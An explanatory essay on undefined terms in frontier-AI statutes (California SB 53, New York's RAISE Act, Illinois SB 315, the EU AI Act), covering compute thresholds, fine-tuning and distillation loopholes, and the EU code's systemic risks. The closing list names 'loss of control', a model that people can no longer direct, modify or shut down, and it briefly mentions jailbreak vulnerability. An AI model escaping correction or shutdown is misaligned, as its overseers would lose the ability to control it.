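# Undefined Terms in AI Statutes and What Happens Without an Enforcement Doctrine

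## How statutory terms get their meaning

AI laws attach duties to categories. In California, for example, a company with enough revenue must publish a safety plan if it trains a "frontier model" and must report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The scope of each duty depends on terms like these, and courts and regulators have yet to work out what many of them cover. A term is undefined if a legal duty depends on it and the statute does not settle how it applies, either because the statute does not define it or because the definition uses words as open to interpretation as the term itself.

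The largest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Three American states have since passed narrower laws on the developers of the most powerful models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois came third with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). According to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

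Lawmakers have come to agree on duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared nine bills, codes and company proposals up to June 2026. It found the same core duties in almost all of them, which were to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce the risks. The remaining disagreements were over definitions and scope.

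### Kinds of undefined term

The simplest case is a term with no definition. SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through conduct such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "property", but not "materially contribute". The statute therefore doesn't specify whether a model that supplied one step out of a hundred in an attack would have materially contributed to it.

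The legislature wanted "frontier model" to cover the most advanced systems and defined it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A developer can count operations, so it can tell whether the definition covers its model. It is less clear whether the threshold still identifies the models the legislature had in mind.

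Other definitions replace one open phrase with several. SB 53's compute threshold applies only to a "foundation model", defined as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but for a very large model trained on protein sequences, whether the law applies could depend on how broad the data set and how wide the range of tasks must be.

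California and New York each define "artificial intelligence model" in their own statutes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* drops that definition and takes the meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a law about digital copies of people's voices and images. The borrowing has little effect for now, because the compute threshold mostly determines what the statute covers. But an amendment to the voice law, made with actors and singers in mind, could change the reach of a statute about mass-casualty risks. Such borrowing is common. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, found that drafters reuse definitions wholesale across laws with quite different goals, often with little awareness of the assumptions built into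 them.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegation

A term can be unsettled in ways that call for different remedies. "Broad data set" is vague: it has clear cases at either end and no sharp line between them, and more careful reading will not produce one. Someone has to draw it. (A penal law vague enough to deny people fair notice can also fail under the US Constitution, which is a separate question.)

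A provision is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains an ambiguity unrelated to AI. The phrase "arising from a single incident", which is followed by a list of the kinds of model conduct that count, could modify only the property damage named just before it, or the deaths and injuries as well. On the first reading, 60 deaths in 60 unrelated incidents would qualify, even if none involved the listed conduct. The second reading is surely better, and a court could reach it with the ordinary tools of interpretation, but those tools would not help it decide how broad a data set has to be.

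A legislature can also let another body decide what a term covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the "high impact capabilities" that mark it as posing systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission change that number. In California, the final version of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency replace the compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature, but requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update "frontier model" and two related definitions.

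SB 53 also lets the developer determine when a model has been "substantially modified." The developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases such a version, and its safety framework must explain how it makes that determination.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists also sort legal commands by when they get their content. Most later writers start from the account in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. A rule has its content before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides whether a particular driver's speed was excessive.

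For Kaplow, the choice between rules and standards is largely about where to spend money. A rule costs more to write, since lawmakers must find out in advance what the right number is. A standard costs less to write but more to apply, because everyone subject to it has to guess what it requires and every court has to start from the facts. Rules are therefore better when the same conduct recurs often, and standards are better when the conduct is rare or varied, because the savings from a precise rule don't cover its cost if the event may happen only once.

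Frontier AI fits this scheme awkwardly. The disasters that the state laws address are rare, which favours standards, but the duties to assess and report risk recur with every new model, which favours rules. In practice the statutes combine a rule ("more than 50 people") and a standard ("foreseeable and material risk") in a single sentence, and the number has no effect until someone decides what "material" means.

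Legal standards become more predictable with use, because each decision helps people anticipate the next. An enforcement doctrine is the settled body of guidance, decisions and court rulings that results, and it lets people predict how an authority will apply a term. American merger law has a mature one. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition", wording no more precise than anything in SB 53. But the antitrust agencies have published numerical measures of market concentration, courts have decided merger cases for a century, and a competent lawyer can usually forecast which deals will draw a challenge. SB 53, by contrast, had been in force for only eleven months by December 2026.

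### Four channels

Guidance is the fastest way to build such a doctrine, because a regulator writes it alone and can replace it within weeks. It does not usually bind courts or, strictly speaking, companies, but a company that follows it can expect the regulator not to take action against it. Because guidance does not determine anyone's legal rights, a company that dislikes it normally cannot sue until the regulator acts on it.

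Unlike guidance, a regulation binds everyone, as long as it stays within the power the legislature gave the agency. To make one, US federal agencies generally have to publish a draft, take comments, answer them, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days after publishing the final text before the regulation takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years. Affected companies can challenge a regulation in court. California law bars an agency from enforcing a guideline that works as a general rule unless the agency has put it through formal rulemaking.

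A code of practice is closer to a negotiated text. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI models between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with input from companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission then judged it adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show compliance by other means. The code therefore has some influence even on companies that reject it. Any revision needs another round of drafting. A company that objects can decline to sign, and can dispute the code's interpretation of the law if the Commission ever penalises it.

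No American state law has a collective code. Under California's SB 53, each large frontier developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and faces a penalty for breaking it. The developer can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards. These recommendations are not yet law.

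Court rulings settle a term's meaning most firmly, but they usually come last. A judge's ruling on what a term means binds the parties and, if it comes from an appeal court, the courts below it. Only a higher court or the legislature can undo it. Courts can rule only if someone brings a case, and in all three states only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. California's SB 53, however, lets employees who work on critical safety risks sue over retaliation if they disclosed, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". A judge hearing such a case would have to consider what the employee could reasonably have taken "catastrophic risk" to mean, so the first judicial interpretation of the phrase might come from an employment dispute.

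The remaining channel is case-by-case enforcement. A regulator brings a claim against a company and wins, loses or settles. The outcome binds only that company, though others look to it for guidance. A single case can move quickly, but a body of cases takes years to accumulate, and settlements leave the meaning of the term unargued. The EU has built this channel into its definition of systemic risk models by letting the Commission designate a particular model even if it falls below the compute threshold. The provider can contest the decision before the EU courts. An American state attorney general cannot make a comparable decision and must file a civil action, so any case that does not settle has to be litigated.

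### How much weight an agency's reading carries

Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, US federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now interpret the statute themselves and give weight to an agency's reading to the extent that its reasoning persuades them.

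*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. A federal energy-efficiency statute defines "small electric motor", but not in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a regulation that covered motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the regulation. Today, unless a court found that Congress had left the question to the department, it would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The department might still win, but not merely because its reading was reasonable.

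Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and the court then checks that the agency stayed within that authority. The introduction to the handbook by Adams and colleagues is therefore wrong to say that policymakers can no longer give executive agencies the job of defining terms. The decision weakened the assumption that an unclear term implicitly authorizes the agency to interpret it. The Institute for Law & AI's paper warns that explicit grants can also be too narrow. For example, an agency with power to update a compute threshold may have no power to switch to another measure once compute stops tracking capability.

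*Loper Bright* also concerns only federal courts and federal agencies, so it does not control how a California judge treats a California agency's view of SB 53. State courts have their own doctrines, which were often less deferential than *Chevron* to begin with. California's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha* (1998) that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances and that courts have the final word on what a statute means. New York's courts tend to defer on questions that call for technical expertise and to decide questions of plain statutory reading themselves. The meaning of "frontier model" could plausibly be a technical question, while "materially contribute" looks like a matter of statutory reading.

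The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not legally binding. The EU's treaties list regulations, directives and decisions as binding acts, but not guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the court held that a national authority could act against an agreement that fell below the market-share thresholds in a Commission notice, because the notice did not bind national authorities or courts. A company that relies on a Commission guideline therefore risks a court reading the Act differently.

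The risk is smaller where the Commission is the enforcer, as it is for general-purpose models. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) the Court of Justice held that by publishing guidelines on how it would set fines, the Commission had limited its own discretion and could not depart from them without good reason. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are therefore a fairly good forecast of what it will do, but a less certain one of how the court will later interpret the Act.

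### The four laws compared

The New York statute has changed most since its passage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's client note. She signed on condition that legislators rewrite it, a common practice of hers that the New York Law Journal (2025) described. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's definitions almost word for word and still does not define "materially contribute" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

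Unlike California, New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the Act. The grant is general and mentions no particular term. To define "materially contribute", the office would have to argue that a power to implement the law includes a power to define its words, which is roughly the position the Department of Energy was in with motors. Illinois gave its emergency management agency no general rulemaking power.

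In California, changing a statutory definition takes a new statute. Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking for recommendations on amending state AI law, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The recommendations came out two months later, but the current wording stays in force until the legislature acts.

The table shows where the laws stood in early December 2026. Its EU row covers only the rules for general-purpose models, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems follow a separate timetable.

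| Law | In effect | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Who may write binding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission, for the compute threshold and the technical criteria; Parliament or Council can object |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | The legislature only; the Department of Technology recommends |
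| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; the new office for missing disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The legislature; possibly the new office, under its general rulemaking power |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for missing disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The legislature only |

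## "Frontier model": a compute number in place of a concept

California, New York and Illinois all define "frontier model" with the same number, 10^26 training operations, which makes it look like the most settled term in these laws. The definition leaves little room for dispute when a company builds a model from scratch and keeps its records. But many companies further train models that others have released, or use a large model to train a small one, and it is unclear which operations they should count.

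### From a stopgap to a statute

The number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order defined that phrase twice. The main definition was based on ability and covered large models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies could not check this ability by counting, so the order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

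The most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the interim threshold was just above the level of any existing model. The Commerce Department never finalised its own conditions, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. By then, California legislators had already copied the interim threshold.

California legislators first used a compute threshold in SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that a developer could reasonably expect to match a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The second test was meant to keep powerful models covered as training methods improved. After industry objections, the Assembly replaced it with a cost floor, and the final bill covered a newly trained model only if it passed 10^26 operations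 and the computing cost more than $100 million. The May definition would have widened as training became more efficient, whereas the final one would have narrowed as computing became cheaper.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of compute thresholds by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath. The next bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but not the benchmark test or the cost floor. It adds a revenue test, which applies to developers rather than models. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the full set of duties, while smaller ones publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents.

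New York's RAISE Act originally had its own cost floor and a clause on distilled models. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both with California's language, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A number that began as a reporting trigger will therefore help determine who has to hire an auditor. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also uses that number.

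The compute threshold no longer means what it did in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If nobody raises the threshold, "frontier model" will come to mean little more than "large model".

### A definition in California, a presumption in Europe

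In the three states, the compute threshold is the only test of whether a foundation model is a frontier model, regardless of how capable the model is. The EU AI Act uses its threshold, 10^25, only to presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument.

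The European threshold is ten times lower and so covers more models, but it should work better over time. A provider whose model used 2 × 10^25 operations can argue more strongly each year that its model has fallen behind others. A California developer with an unremarkable model at 1.2 × 10^26 cannot make that argument. It can, however, tell whether its model is covered without asking anyone, which helps when planning a training run.

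A third set of thresholds applies to American investment in Chinese AI companies. A Treasury Department rule in force since January 2025 prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if they used mainly biological sequence data, and requires notice of others starting at 10^23. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither the EU nor the American regulators explained why they chose their thresholds. The differences could be reasonable, since an investment control and a safety law have different aims. But without stated reasons, it is hard to tell when a threshold no longer serves its purpose.

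### Whose operations count

SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers, as CSIS points out, so the definition of "developer" matters a great deal.

SB 53's compute total, in the text that AGORA reproduces, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on new data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) "or other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The sum is easy when a company continues training its own model. When it builds on someone else's, "the developer" could mean whoever made the latest changes, with the original run counted no matter who paid for it, or it could mean only a developer adding to its own earlier work. The Act defines "frontier developer" but not "developer".

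SB 53 does not define "material modification" either. An intermediate draft of SB 1047 defined a similar phrase, "post-training modification", which covered fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The omission matters less for the compute total than it might seem, because giving a model tools or removing its safeguards takes very little computing. The harder cases are compute-intensive steps that don't obviously modify anything, such as running an existing model for weeks to generate training text for a new one. A recital of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards the total, but SB 53 does not mention it.

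Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The same guidelines use 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign that a model is general-purpose.

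A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate this, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 if it doesn't. The Commission chose this fraction, which isn't in the Act, and describes it as indicative, so a court could take a different view of when a modifier becomes a provider.

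### One model under both laws

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work. Company B, unrelated to A, downloads the model and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

In California, A's own model stays below the threshold. B's version exceeds it if the law adds operations across companies, which would make it a frontier model. But the duties fall on a frontier developer, which the Act defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing to do so. B has used a fifth of that amount, so on a literal reading nobody is responsible for the model. The way to avoid this result is to argue that the definition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, that these include the rule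 for adding up operations, and that A's total therefore counts toward B's.

According to Curl (2025) in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to count the base model's computing toward a fine-tuned model's total. He worries that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open Qwen models, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. He suggests counting the full total but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business.

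The enacted wording may not need that repair. A student might spend a weekend fine-tuning an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and then share the result. If the original model's operations count toward hers, she is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report. In its findings, the legislature mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and it is hard to believe that it meant to cover her. Counting only a person's own operations avoids this result.

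But the narrow reading leaves a loophole. SB 53 adds together the revenues of affiliated companies but not their computing, so a corporate group might avoid the compute threshold by training a base model in one subsidiary and fine-tuning it in another. A court would have grounds to reject this, since the Act calls for liberal construction to serve its purposes, but it would have to explain why "the person" means two companies. Little money is at stake for smaller firms, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

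In Europe, A's model used nine times the compute that triggers the presumption, so the duties apply to A from the start unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. B's modification used 22% of A's training compute, which is below the one-third limit, so B is not a provider of the model. But if A has kept its figure secret and B cannot estimate it, B's limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The same fine-tuning run used six times that amount, so B becomes a provider. B could often estimate A's figure from the size of the model and its training data, which would restore the higher limit.

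The table varies the facts, with A's model fixed at 9 × 10^25 operations.

| What B does | SB 53, counting only B's operations | SB 53, counting A's as well | AI Act, under the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 × 10^25, knows A's total | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not a provider |
| Adds 2 × 10^25, cannot learn or estimate A's total | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer, but B cannot tell | Provider |
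| Adds 4 × 10^25, knows A's total | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider (44% of the original) |
| Adds 1.1 × 10^26, knows A's total | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider |

The second row is the difficult one for California. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen, so neither a company building on Qwen nor a regulator can be sure of the total. SB 53 has no substitute figure for such cases.

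### Distillation, and strong models below the line

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computing. SB 53 adds up the operations used for a model and for modifications to a "preceding foundation model". A student with fresh weights does not seem to be a modified teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. If the developer had instead pruned the teacher, deleting some of its weights and retraining the rest, it would have modified an existing model, and the whole original training run would count. The same company could therefore make two small models with nearly the same abilities from the same teacher and have only one exceed the compute threshold.

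Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher model's computing, but acknowledges that this blurs the boundary between models and that the computing would often be hard to trace. New York's original definition covered models distilled from frontier models, but no American state law now does so expressly. In the EU, the operations used to run the teacher to produce training text would count as synthetic data generation, but those used to train the teacher apparently would not. The Commission could still designate a strong student model individually.

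Distillation is only one way for a capable model to stay under 10^26. Training methods keep improving, and Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Anthropic, in endorsing SB 53, called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that it might miss some powerful models.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Its latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) than comparable American models. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it appears, because vulnerability to jailbreaking reflects how well a company has guarded its model, while SB 53 is about models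 capable of helping to cause mass casualties. A poorly guarded model with modest abilities poses little threat of that kind. The worry is a poorly guarded model with strong abilities, which efficiency gains make more likely every year.

The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require more legislation. For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. The whistleblower chapter is broader because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from a distilled model that the disclosure duties don't cover.

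### Who can change the number

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 placed duties on a "large developer", and from January 2027 the attorney general would have defined that term by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 1047 would have let an agency reset only the compute numbers, but the SB 53 draft would apparently have let the attorney general replace compute with another measure altogether. The main limit was that the attorney general could not bring in poorly resourced developers, or ones well behind the frontier, without new legislation.

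By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns had replaced the power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology. Curl is therefore mistaken in writing that the department "can update" the definition. The bill's revenue threshold also rose from $100 million to $500 million, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

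The department does not appear to have recommended anything yet. It took public comments on "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" until the end of May 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August the state's register of agency reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and none seems to have come out by early December. The Governor of California released separate recommendations in November from the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent body. Their baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which raises the question of whether a compute threshold should still decide who is covered.

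Even if a recommendation came promptly, an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, by which time Epoch AI expects dozens of models to exceed the compute threshold.

### Bright lines and capability tests

The argument for compute is mainly that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then benchmarks capture the abilities of general-purpose models poorly. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think compute is the wrong metric but still want a bright line, because they expect a test with several qualitative parts to create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

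They also object that developers might stop training just short of a compute threshold and release models that are more error-prone than they need to be, or choose designs because they use fewer operations. This seems unlikely to matter much under the current state laws, since a company that can afford to train at 10^26 operations will hardly give up a better model to avoid publishing a safety plan. The incentive would grow if the same threshold triggered mandatory standards or shutdown orders.

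American export controls on supercomputers show how a technical threshold can fail. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second, a measure known as MTOPS. Commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. The measure itself also became inadequate. Government auditors warned in 2000 that foreign buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together to get the performance the controls were supposed to deny them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. In 2006 the Commerce Department adopted a different measure.

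The government in that case could change the threshold, and did, but that was not enough. Changing the threshold helps when the same technology becomes more powerful, but not when people reach the same capability another way, as buyers did by linking computers and as developers now do with distillation. Manufacturers also lobbied hard when the threshold covered ordinary machines, while companies selling powerful systems that fall below it have no reason to say so.

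None of this shows that a capability test would have worked better. An exporter in 1995 could look up a machine's MTOPS rating, but could not easily have said whether it was good enough to simulate a nuclear explosion. The episode supports using a number that some authority can both change and replace, with a way to cover cases the number misses. The AI Act comes closer to this than SB 53 does, because the Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and designate individual models. The drawback is that a provider whose model falls below 10^25 operations cannot be certain it will stay outside the category. But designation takes a formal decision, so the provider would learn of its new status before anyone penalised it for ignoring the duties.

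Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The usual objection is that developers could not know before training whether the law applies to them. This objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a licensing law, because a developer must publish its transparency report only when it deploys a model, and by then it has normally run the capability tests. Timing matters more for the safety framework and the assessments of internal use, which address dangers that can arise before release.

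California's Department of Technology could recommend a combined definition, in which compute determines who must test and the results determine who bears the heavier duties. But its instructions under SB 53 favor compute alone. The Act directs it to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, and compute does well on all of these. The department must also align with any definition in federal law, so far as that fits the Act's purposes, and the draft before Congress uses 10^26 operations.

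## "Systemic risk": a defined term filled in by a code of practice

The compute threshold in the EU AI Act determines which providers of general-purpose models have heavier duties, but not what those duties cover. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", so they need to know which risks are systemic. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" is about as open-ended as the term itself. Much of the term's present meaning comes from a voluntary code that independent experts finished a year after the Act passed.

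The systemic risk category was a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the law before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and its draft sorted AI systems by intended use, but a chatbot has no single use. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe what followed in Aspen Digital's collection of definitions. The Parliament wanted public disclosures from all foundation models, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities. The final Act kept the Commission's tiers and left much of their content to a code of practice.

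### The definition clause by clause

The Act first defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It then defines "systemic risk" in one long sentence, which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 3*. The table breaks that sentence into its parts.

| Words of the definition | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Whether a risk counts if weaker software poses it too |
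| "significant impact on the Union market" | How large the impact must be, and how to measure harm that isn't economic |
| "due to their reach" | Whether wide use is enough without advanced abilities |
| "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Who must be able to foresee them, and how far ahead |
| "the society as a whole" | How many people a harm must touch |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | How far a harm must spread among the companies that build on the model |

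People involved in drafting the code argued over the word "specific", according to Lenhart and colleagues. Discrimination and manipulative design have been problems in ordinary software for decades. Suppose employers across Europe use an advanced model to screen job applications, and it favours men. The harm is foreseeable and widespread, but a much simpler program could cause it too. The bias falls outside the definition if "specific" means that the risk would not exist without advanced capabilities, but it may fall inside if the word means that those capabilities make the risk worse.

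The ordinary meaning of "specific" favours the narrower reading. But the definition expressly mentions fundamental rights, and a court might hesitate to adopt a reading that gives those words little effect. The narrower reading would still give them some effect, because a model able to read and summarise every message sent in a country would threaten privacy in a way that older software could not.

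The definition refers to the Union market because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. The wording makes little difference for an attack that kills thousands of people, since that would plainly affect the market too. It matters more for slow harms. If chatbots gradually made voters less willing to trust election results, the damage could be serious even if any effect on trade was hard to detect.

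### Capability measured against itself

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities recursive. A risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Neither definition specifies how dangerous a capability has to be.

Article 51 doesn't settle what "systemic risk" means either, because it doesn't require anyone to identify a particular risk. A model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. "With systemic risk" is therefore mostly a label for powerful models.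 A model's actual risks affect its classification only if the provider tries to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

The definition still has meaning even though it is relative. Anyone with a tape measure can identify the tallest pupils in a class. The Act's definition is harder to apply because it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or which capabilities to compare. A model might match the leaders at finding software flaws and trail them at everything else.

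Under a relative test, a risk can also stop counting as systemic while the model remains just as dangerous. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, but by then it will probably be far behind the most advanced models, and the risk will no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities. There is a case for no longer restricting such models, because restricting one achieves little once many others can do the same thing. The code's security duties follow this logic and exempt a model if anyone can download a more capable one. But the argument works only if the other models are easy to get.

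Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to use when it designates individual models. They include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the model's autonomy. Only the criterion on market reach includes a number. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey also gives a figure of one million end users, which the annex does not contain. Carey says the Act does not weight the criteria, and that it is unclear whether the Commission must consider all of them.

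The reach criterion fits badly with a definition of systemic risk based on capabilities. Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, so it could in principle designate a cheap, popular model well behind the frontier. On a literal reading, the provider would then have to assess risks specific to capabilities the model doesn't have.

Under the European Union's *Article 51* (2024), the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A recital in the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and risk. But even a perfect threshold would only identify the providers, and they would still need a list of risks to assess.

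### What the code added

The list came from the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote the chapter on systemic risk, *Safety and Security* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). The regulatory news service MLex reported that before the first draft, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta answered questions about their existing practices.

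The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. Signatories must treat four "specified" risks as systemic for every covered model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons significantly easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
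- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

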